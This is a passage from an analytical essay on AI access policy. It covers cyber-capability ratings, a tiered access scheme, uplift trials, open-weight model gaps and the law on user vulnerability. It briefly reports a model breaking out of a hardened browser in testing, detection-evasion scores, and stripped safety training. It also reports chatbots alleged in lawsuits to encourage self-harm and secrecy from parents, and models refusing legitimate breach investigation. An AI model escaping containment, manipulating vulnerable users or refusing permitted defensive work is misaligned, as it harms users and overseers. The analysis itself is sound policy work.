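Several evaluations supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

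AISI's results support the rating, particularly the second criterion, but a little less strongly than they first appear to, because a model that starts with a foothold hasn't carried out the whole attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It reports that the model succeeded in every network attack simulation, but that this success didn't extend to "fully hardened targets". The model also scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% to Sol's 51%).

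These findings can all be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and OpenAI's browser, AISI's network and Irregular's targets may have quite different levels of protection. That makes a threshold that depends on the word hard to apply. It is also a reason why the company that sells a model shouldn't be the only one to test it, although here OpenAI gave its own model a stricter rating than Irregular's results alone would suggest.

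OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to users of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. Other users could have the model with stronger refusals, so the restriction applied only to the dangerous abilities.

### Toh and Jain's three tiers

Most capability thresholds determine what a developer must do. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the US, want one that determines who may have access to the system. They propose that access should be narrower and more conditional when a system is more capable, more autonomous or more likely to cause serious harm, and should also depend on how safe the system has proved to be. This principle is looser than the legal test of proportionality, which a restriction also fails if a milder one would work.

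They divide systems into three tiers:

| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and AI literacy | Research and development | Work with the highest capability and stakes |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| Users | Anyone, even anonymously | Registered users, with more checks as capability rises | Vetted organisations and purposes |
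| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | No public download |
| Records | None required | Users identified, use recorded | Full identity checks and logs |

A regulator would place each system in a tier by rating it on four axes. Toh and Jain would rate capability using compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities, and would give the dangerous-ability tests the most weight when deciding between Tiers 2 and 3.

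Autonomy runs from level 0, where the system only answers requests, to level 4, where it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. At level 2, the system carries out multi-step plans while a person checks its progress. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world, which already pushes it towards Tier 3.

The third axis is the domain, because the same mistake does more damage in a power grid than in a recipe app. The fourth combines the declared use with evidence of safety, such as test results, incident records and whether the safeguards withstand attempts to remove them.

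Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Here T_C is the tier for capability, T_A for autonomy, T_D for domain and T_S for use and safety. A second formula limits how broad the access may be:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. B is the highest X the regulator allows. B must not rise when capability, autonomy or the stakes of the domain rise, and it must not fall when S, the measure of use and safety, improves. Toh and Jain add a ceiling, C_max, above which B is 0 and nobody should build or deploy the system.

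They also connect B to expected harm:

B(C, A, D, S) = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

R is the expected risk, and R_max is the most the regulator will tolerate. K is how much control remains over the system through measures such as logs, updates and the power to withdraw access. K falls as access broadens and rises as S improves. The regulator looks for the broadest access that keeps R within R_max. At X = 1, no control remains. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

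### Two invented systems

Suppose a university lab builds a small model that proposes changes to proteins. Training it took 10^22 operations, it answers one request at a time, and in tests it offered little help with anything dangerous. The lab wants to publish the weights for other researchers.

Now suppose an education company builds a tutor for 14-year-olds on one of the strongest models available. The tutor can only answer questions, it has no tools, and a filter blocks topics outside the school syllabus. A regulator might rate the two like this:

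| Axis | Protein model | Classroom tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1: small, with weak test results | 3: built on a frontier model |
| Autonomy | 1: only answers requests | 1: only answers requests |
| Domain | 3: biological design | 1: school lessons |
| Use and safety | 2: offered for research | 1: offered for education |
| **Overall tier** | **3** | **3** |

The protein model is in Tier 3 because Toh and Jain list biological design as a high-consequence domain. The lab couldn't publish the weights and would have to vet each organisation that wanted them. But Toh and Jain also write that a system in such a domain deserves a higher tier than a general-purpose system of *equivalent capability*. On that reading, a weak protein model might move up only from Tier 1 to Tier 2, where open weights are still possible. The formula can't settle this because it rates the domain separately from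 capability. Tier 2 seems better for this model, since the tests found little danger.

The tutor's rating is stranger, because pupils would need full identity checks and logs to practise fractions on a Tier 3 system. Toh and Jain would probably reply that the company should use a smaller model, because people can learn without the most capable one. That is often true, but a stronger model may be better at working out why a pupil is confused.

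The company could ask the regulator to test the tutor with its filter on. But under the scheme, a stated purpose can't lower the tier set by a system's capability, and evidence of safety mainly affects the conditions within a tier. OpenAI's approach to Astra would suit the tutor better, because the company could offer the lessons freely and restrict the dangerous abilities, provided that the filter works. Astra's safeguards still let some requests through. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

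### What the formulas leave open

The conditions on B restrict its direction but not its level. A regulator could satisfy them by setting B at 0 for every system, because B would then never rise. It could also satisfy them by setting B at 1 for everything below C_max and 0 at C_max, which is close to the open-access regime that Toh and Jain criticise. The formula with R_max does require a level, but somebody still has to estimate the risk and decide how much is tolerable. The meaning of X = 0.5 is also unclear in practice, since it might mean that half the public can use the system anonymously or that everyone can use it after showing a passport.

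Letting the highest axis decide makes sense because a low score on one axis, such as autonomy, shouldn't cancel out a serious danger on another. A model that could help make a biological weapon might score 3, 1, 1 and 1, and a regulator who took the average would rate it only 1.5.

But taking the highest rating makes overrating more likely. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes, and the regulator has an independent 10% chance of overrating it on each. The chance of getting all four right is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so roughly a third of such systems would be put in too strict a tier. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting developers challenge a single rating with new evidence.

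The rule can also be too lenient. A system that scores 2 on every axis gets the same tier as one that scores 2 on capability and 1 on everything else. Toh and Jain themselves argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse, but taking the maximum score doesn't reflect that effect. B could account for the combination, but only if the regulator designs it to.

S has a different problem because it combines declared purpose and demonstrated safety in one measure. Better evidence of safety can reasonably allow broader access, but it is much less clear how to put purposes on the same scale. An untested spelling app has a harmless purpose but poor evidence of safety, while a thoroughly tested power station controller has good evidence but a more dangerous purpose. Giving each a single number would hide the reason for any conditions placed on it. Separate measures would be clearer and would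 let a regulator ask for more testing without disputing the product's purpose.

Toh and Jain's summary of Tier 3 refers to systems "at or near the frontier", so a model could drop out of the tier because a better one appeared, even though it could still do the same damage. The dangerous-ability tests they prefer avoid this problem if the pass mark stays fixed. A regulator might still relax the conditions if defenders have repaired the relevant weaknesses, or if people can get the same ability from open-weight models. Those models trailed leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

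Toh and Jain acknowledge several limitations. Their scheme needs institutions to assign the tiers and run access, and it relies on a science of testing that is still young. Restricting frontier systems also concentrates power, which they hope to reduce by keeping Tier 2 broad and giving vetted researchers and auditors access to Tier 3. Model files can leak, and some developers will publish theirs anyway, so regulators would have to coordinate across borders. Even then, Toh and Jain expect the scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

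Toh and Jain present the scheme as a set of rules for users, but none of its four axes measures a user's skill, record or vulnerability. Tier 1 allows anonymous use because the systems are weak, though a weak chatbot could still give terrible advice to someone in crisis. Tier 3 requires vetting but doesn't define who should pass. If a hospital's security engineer and a beginner in network security applied for the same model, the formulas would produce the same result for both.

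## Foreseeable impact: what difference a grant of access makes

A rating of the system isn't enough to predict what will happen if a particular group of people gets to use it. Some of them may cause harm, but a few of those would have caused it anyway with a search engine, a textbook or a rival's model. Denying access can also cause harm, for example if it stops an engineer from finding a security flaw in a hospital's network.

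The impact of granting access is therefore the expected harm with access minus the expected harm without it:

Impact = N × (p₁s₁ − p₀s₀)

N is the number of people who get access. For someone with access, p₁ is the yearly chance of carrying out a serious attack, and s₁ is the average damage such an attack does. For someone without access, these are p₀ and s₀.

### A worked example

Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a million people want to use a model, and that each has a 2 in 10 million chance of carrying out a serious attack in a given year with it and a 1.5 in 10 million chance without it. The expected number of attacks is then 0.2 a year with access and 0.15 without, so granting access adds 0.05 attacks a year, or one every 20 years. Attributing all 0.2 attacks to the model would overstate its effect fourfold.

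Whether 0.05 attacks a year is a lot depends on what an attack does. If the damage per attack is the same with or without the model, the extra expected harm is:

| Damage per attack | Extra harm per year | Extra harm per user |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500,000 | $0.50 |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $100 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $500 |

If the model is worth $100 a year to the average user, the benefits and harms are equal when each attack does $2 billion in damage. Open access does more good than harm only if the damage per attack is lower than that. This calculation treats one $10 billion disaster as no worse than a thousand attacks costing $10 million each. Many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, because a society can recover from many small losses more easily than from one huge one.

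The model might also make each attack more damaging. Suppose an attack does $10 million of damage without the model and $20 million with it. The extra harm is then 0.2 × $20 million − 0.15 × $10 million, or $2.5 million a year, five times the figure in the table. Most of the extra harm comes from people who would have attacked anyway but now do more damage.

Now suppose a free model appears that is nearly as good, and the chance of an attack without access rises to 1.9 in 10 million. Granting access to the original model then adds only 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. The provider's decision matters less because the free model has made attacks more likely, with 0.19 now expected each year even if the provider turns everyone away.

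Developers can abuse this argument. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, each can say that its own release changes nothing because the other's will do the same harm. Each is right about its own release, but the two releases together still add 0.05 attacks a year. A company acting alone may have to take its rivals' plans as given, but a government that can bind both should compare a world with both models to a world with neither.

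Substitutes shrink the benefits of access as well as the harms, because a user who can't get one model may do almost as well with another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how leading US models declined to help Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigate a security breach. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Without GLM-5.2, the refusals might have left the breach harder to understand. When access mostly helps defenders, granting it can even reduce harm overall.

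### Measuring uplift

Nobody could check the probabilities in the example by counting attacks. Over 20 years, the million people would carry out about four attacks with access and three without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. They set two groups the same tasks and give only one group an AI system.

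For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no lab experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, these novices had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

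The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Neither group got instructions beyond safety training and a general introduction to using AI, and the list of supplies included materials they didn't need.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). But more of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (about 69%, against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

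Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model because so few people finished the harder tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but it might have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

Tests done entirely on computers have found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with only the internet were scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

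Participants in the lab trial had to plan their work as well as do it. If poor planning had been the main obstacle, a fourfold gain in solving problems on paper should have produced a large gain in the lab. Instead, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a beginner needs to see what healthy cells look like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole route, and these two studies illustrate this.

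But the lab trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a lab or join the tasks into one project, so the trial didn't test whether a novice could do all of this alone.

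The age of the models may matter even more. People using AI struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so repeating the trial with current ones would be more useful than further argument about the old result.

The worked example assumed an uplift of 1.33 (2 divided by 1.5), which is close to the lab estimate. Using the two ends of Hong and colleagues' range instead gives between 0.04 fewer and 0.24 more attacks a year. Even that range assumes that the risk of an attack rises in proportion to success in the lab, and that no one new attempts an attack because of AI.

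None of these figures applies to hacking. In biology a person still has to do the lab work, but an AI agent can carry out much of a network attack by itself, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. The uplift for an attacker with no skills may therefore be close to the model's full hacking ability.

### Open weights as the main substitute

An attacker who can't access a closed model can usually download an open-weight one. The impact of restricting the closed model therefore depends heavily on how far behind the open models are.

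On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index of general ability. A publicly available closed model had first reached that score 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of four months for January to May.

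The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that gap for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June, so the gap has stayed roughly the same while the models anyone can download have become better at hacking.

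These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make open models look better than they are.

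A substitute can also be attractive because it is cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford to run it many more times.

### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

People can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a developer that wants to publish weights while limiting their misuse has a reason to leave dangerous skills out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but tried to keep the model's general coding skills.

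The cuts had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

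The released model failed 19% of tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%, but the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A model that gets better at coding in general probably also gets better at finding flaws in code, so removing the obvious material has a limited effect.

Baptista quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, K3.1 Pro easily meets that aim. But a decision about access should compare the model with what people could already download. K3.1 Pro also passes that comparison on Moonshot's own test, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. AISI's results suggest the opposite, since K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. Exploiting a single flaw and working through a whole network are different skills, and K3.1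 Pro may have added more to the second.

The cuts have a downside for defenders too. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing these organisations which flaws in their software are serious.

### What a delay is worth to defenders

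If an open-weight model of similar ability arrives six months later, restricting a closed model mostly gains time. In the worked example, the six-month delay prevents only 0.025 attacks, but defenders can use the time to make later attacks harder. If they repaired enough flaws to cut the number of attacks after release by a quarter, from 0.2 a year to 0.15, they would prevent 0.05 attacks every year for as long as the repairs helped.

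The best example so far is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that similarly capable models, including GLM-5.3, had arrived. Early access seems to have given the defenders a useful head start, although finding a vulnerability isn't the same as fixing it.

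It was shorter if rival closed models count. About a month after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and close their accounts, so its release probably helped attackers less than GLM-5.3's did.

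Security fixes can also reveal flaws to attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out the flaws from such fixes and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. So a head start that produces thousands of fixes protects people only if the fixes reach their computers quickly.

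A head start also leaves out most of the people who need one. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. A small hospital outside Project Glasswing benefits when its suppliers repair the software it buys. But it may get no help with a booking system it wrote itself ten years ago until attackers can download a model of similar ability. This is a reason to give more defenders access during the delay, even though each addition makes a leak or misuse a little more likely.

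### What a provider can foresee

Counting every harm that follows from access would be unreasonable. No sensible check would predict that a student who learns chemistry from a chatbot will poison someone 20 years later. Courts face a similar problem when someone lends a dangerous object. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, the lender may be liable if the borrower hurts somebody with the object and the lender knew, or had reason to know, that the borrower was likely to use it dangerously.

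The standard example is lending a car to a friend who is drunk. The doctrine can also apply to sales. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also mentions youth and inexperience, so a person can be unfit to borrow something without meaning any harm.

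An AI company sometimes gets a clear warning. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that he wants to shut down his former employer's network, and the next day applies for a version that refuses fewer requests. If the company knows about the conversation and approves him anyway, it can foresee the harm. Usually, though, it knows only that a few of its million customers will do something terrible. A car dealer likewise knows that some customers will drive drunk, but isn't liable for every customer who does.

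Knowing about a group may sometimes be enough to make harm foreseeable. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), the Michigan Supreme Court left it to a jury to decide whether companies had been negligent in marketing slingshots directly to children. The companies knew their customers were children, even though they couldn't have known which child would injure a friend.

The comparison works better for hosted models than for open weights. Someone who lends a car and later learns that the driver is drunk may be unable to get it back. An AI company can close an account within minutes, so its responsibility should depend on what it learns during use as well as what it knew at the start. A developer that publishes weights can act only on what it foresees before release.

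Negligent entrustment would make a poor access policy on its own. The "reason to know" standard doesn't generally require a lender to investigate, so a company that asks its customers nothing might be safer in court than one that checks them and misses something. Rules that specify the checks in advance would avoid rewarding ignorance. The doctrine also developed around physical objects, and courts might not extend it to an online service.

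### An agent that does something its user didn't intend

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy up a customer database, and it deletes 3,000 orders that it has mistaken for duplicates. The owner had no bad intentions, so a background check would have found nothing. The owner's inexperience may be part of the explanation, but the agent itself may also be unreliable, and the company that built it is likely to know more about that than the owner does.

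This case also involves two grants of access: the company gave the owner access to the agent, and the owner gave the agent access to the database. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing about much larger losses of control over AI, recommend considering where and why people use a system, what it can reach, and what they have authorised it to do. They also recommend giving it only the permissions its task requires.

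By that standard, the harm to the shop was foreseeable. It was obvious that an agent with permission to delete orders might delete the wrong ones, even though nobody could have predicted which. The owner could have let the agent work on a copy, or the company could have made it ask before deleting anything.

The comparison with no access still applies, because tired employees also delete data by mistake. If employees would ruin 2 databases in every 1,000 and agents would ruin 3, the impact of using agents is 1 more ruined database in every 1,000, not counting the hours they save.

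### Harm that appears only when millions do the same thing

The formula multiplies each person's extra risk by the number of people, so it misses harm that depends on many people acting at once. Suppose a bank can pay out 50,000 customers in a day. A rumour spreads that it is in trouble, and customers ask their AI agents to move their savings if that seems wise, which it does for each customer individually. The bank copes if 40,000 agents move the money, but fails if 60,000 do. Refusing one customer access to an agent would not prevent the failure, but refusing all of them might.

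For harm like this, a regulator has to compare everyone having access with nobody having it, instead of adding up individual risks. Bank runs happened long before AI, so the impact of access is only the increase in their likelihood or speed. Access could well cause such an increase. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when essential institutions depend on shared models, failures may happen together instead of staying isolated. The same could be true of bank customers. Those who asked their friends would get different answers at different times, but if most of them used the same two or three models, they might all get the same answer within minutes.

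Negligent entrustment doesn't help here, and neither would testing or vetting the customers, because none of them is unfit. The AI company may be the only one that can see 60,000 agents preparing the same transfer, so it is in the best position to foresee the harm. It could slow the transfers or warn the bank, and the bank could limit withdrawals for a day, without either deciding who deserves to use an agent.

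## Vulnerability: conditions meant to protect the user

A chatbot can harm its own user, for example by encouraging a delusion or taking up evenings the user would otherwise have spent with friends. Age limits, break reminders and crisis messages are meant to prevent this. They are harder to justify than a check meant to stop hackers from harming other people, because they restrict the same person they are supposed to help.

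### What makes a user vulnerable

A user is vulnerable if using a system puts them at heightened risk of harm. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), treats vulnerability as a relation, in which a person is vulnerable to somebody else and to a particular kind of harm. A widower who talks to a companion app every night is vulnerable to the company that runs it, because it could shut the app down, but he isn't vulnerable in that way to the company that makes his spreadsheet. Goodin argues that the duty to protect someone falls on whoever has the power to harm them, which here means the app company.

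The legal theorist Martha Fineman objects to treating vulnerability as a feature of certain groups. *Vulnerability*, an essay on the NYU Press website, draws on her view that all living beings are vulnerable throughout their lives, for example to disease and disaster, and that talk of "vulnerable populations" obscures this. Her view is a good reason to make the ordinary product safe for everyone. But if everyone is always vulnerable, a company can't use vulnerability to decide whom to protect first.

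Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, argued that their field relied on the idea without having a proper theory of it. In the introduction to a later collection of essays, also called *Vulnerability*, they keep both views and distinguish three sources of vulnerability:

- *Inherent* vulnerability comes from being human, with a body that gets ill and a need for other people.
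- *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as a divorce or losing a job.
- *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive relationships or unjust institutions, or from an attempt to help that makes things worse.

They also distinguish a potential vulnerability from one already causing trouble. Most 15-year-olds who use ChatGPT have only the potential kind.

The main practical distinction for access conditions is between users who are vulnerable because they belong to a group, such as children, and those who are in a passing state, such as a manic episode. A provider can check age once, at sign-up, because childhood lasts for years and a passport can prove someone's age. A manic episode might start suddenly and end within two weeks, and no document shows it, so a provider can only notice a crisis like this by monitoring what the person writes. Age is also a crude guide to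 risk, since an age limit restricts a sensible 17-year-old but doesn't protect a 40-year-old who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts.

### Restricting people for their own good

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". Vetting someone who wants a hacking tool easily meets Mill's standard, but limiting an adult's time with a chatbot for their own good doesn't.

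Mill didn't apply the principle to children, and he thought anyone could pull back a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If the bridge is only risky, a bystander should warn the man and then let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. Some people talking to chatbots late at night are probably agitated or absorbed enough for that last exception to apply.

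In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially involuntary, or if it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism, which he rejected, overrides even free and informed choices. He thought ignorance, manipulation, mental illness and strong emotion could all make a choice less voluntary, and he required more voluntariness when the harm was severe or irreversible.

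Interrupting a role-play to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide is soft paternalism. Banning companion apps for all lonely adults would be hard paternalism, because many of them know what they are using and want it anyway.

Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with coercion by society and the state. A company that closes an account isn't coercing anyone in the same way, and the user can often go elsewhere. But the company still owes customers who depend on its product a reason for closing their accounts. And a law that requires every company to turn someone away is coercion in Mill's sense.

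### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so if the rates still hold, each of the 0.15% groups includes about 1.5 million people a week.

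These numbers show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not how many it harmed. Some of those people would have been in the same state without it, and some may have felt better after the conversation. OpenAI also warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can change the results a lot.

The rarity of crises also makes it hard to act on a warning sign. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis, and the detector flags 1,350 of them along with 9,985 others, so only about one flagged user in eight is in crisis. Showing a helpline number to everyone flagged does very little harm to the other seven, but closing the flagged accounts would lock out thousands of people by mistake.

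### What trials and surveys have found

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but loneliness may be why they use chatbots so much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to a type of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start.

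However, the participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have led someone both to talk more and to become lonelier. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it. The trial also didn't include very heavy use, since even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

Experiments that take chatbots away give better evidence of whether they cause loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about 0.1 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile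 of loneliness to the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey. But giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general psychological well-being. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This could have distorted the comparison, but the result remained when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for it. The sample was also limited to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The trial is good evidence of a small social harm to ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about people in crisis or people who have nobody to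 ask for everyday help.

A chatbot's design seems to matter as well. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an open-weight model to be more or less friendly and personal. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, the versions that sought a relationship were at first 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. People still felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warmer versions ended, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

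This bears on Feinberg's test, because if a product makes people want it more while they enjoy it less, their continued use is weaker evidence that it is good for them. But a difference of 6 points is far short of addiction, and people keep many habits they enjoy less than they used to.

AI companions may relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a person, but participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand, which may have given those partners an advantage.

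Much of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what teenagers remember of their conversations and how they interpreted them. The review also cites a study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so at least part of the correlation between poor mental health and heavy use exists because poor mental health leads to heavy use.

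Psychiatrists have also described people whose delusions seemed to grow in conversation with a chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* collects such cases, which show that the danger is plausible but not how common it is. Another review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats it as documented that some subgroups become dependent on chatbots or replace human contact with them, but causal effects across a population have not yet been measured.

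Overall, the average effect on adults looks small, so it is a weak reason to restrict everyone. But an unknown number of people come to serious harm, and even rare deaths are a strong reason to handle crises properly.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) names them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped some to plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits were already under way.

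Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states argue that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing.

OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, that no system is perfect, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

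A chat log records what ChatGPT wrote to someone who later died, but no one can use it to prove what that person would have done otherwise. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they may only need to show that OpenAI deceived its customers about safety. A victory would therefore be weaker evidence that chatbots cause suicides than the headlines would probably suggest.

Montana is one of the eight states and was also the first to pass a right-to-compute law. These positions are compatible because a state can leave people free to use a chatbot and still sue a company that misdescribes it.

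### Age limits and the law

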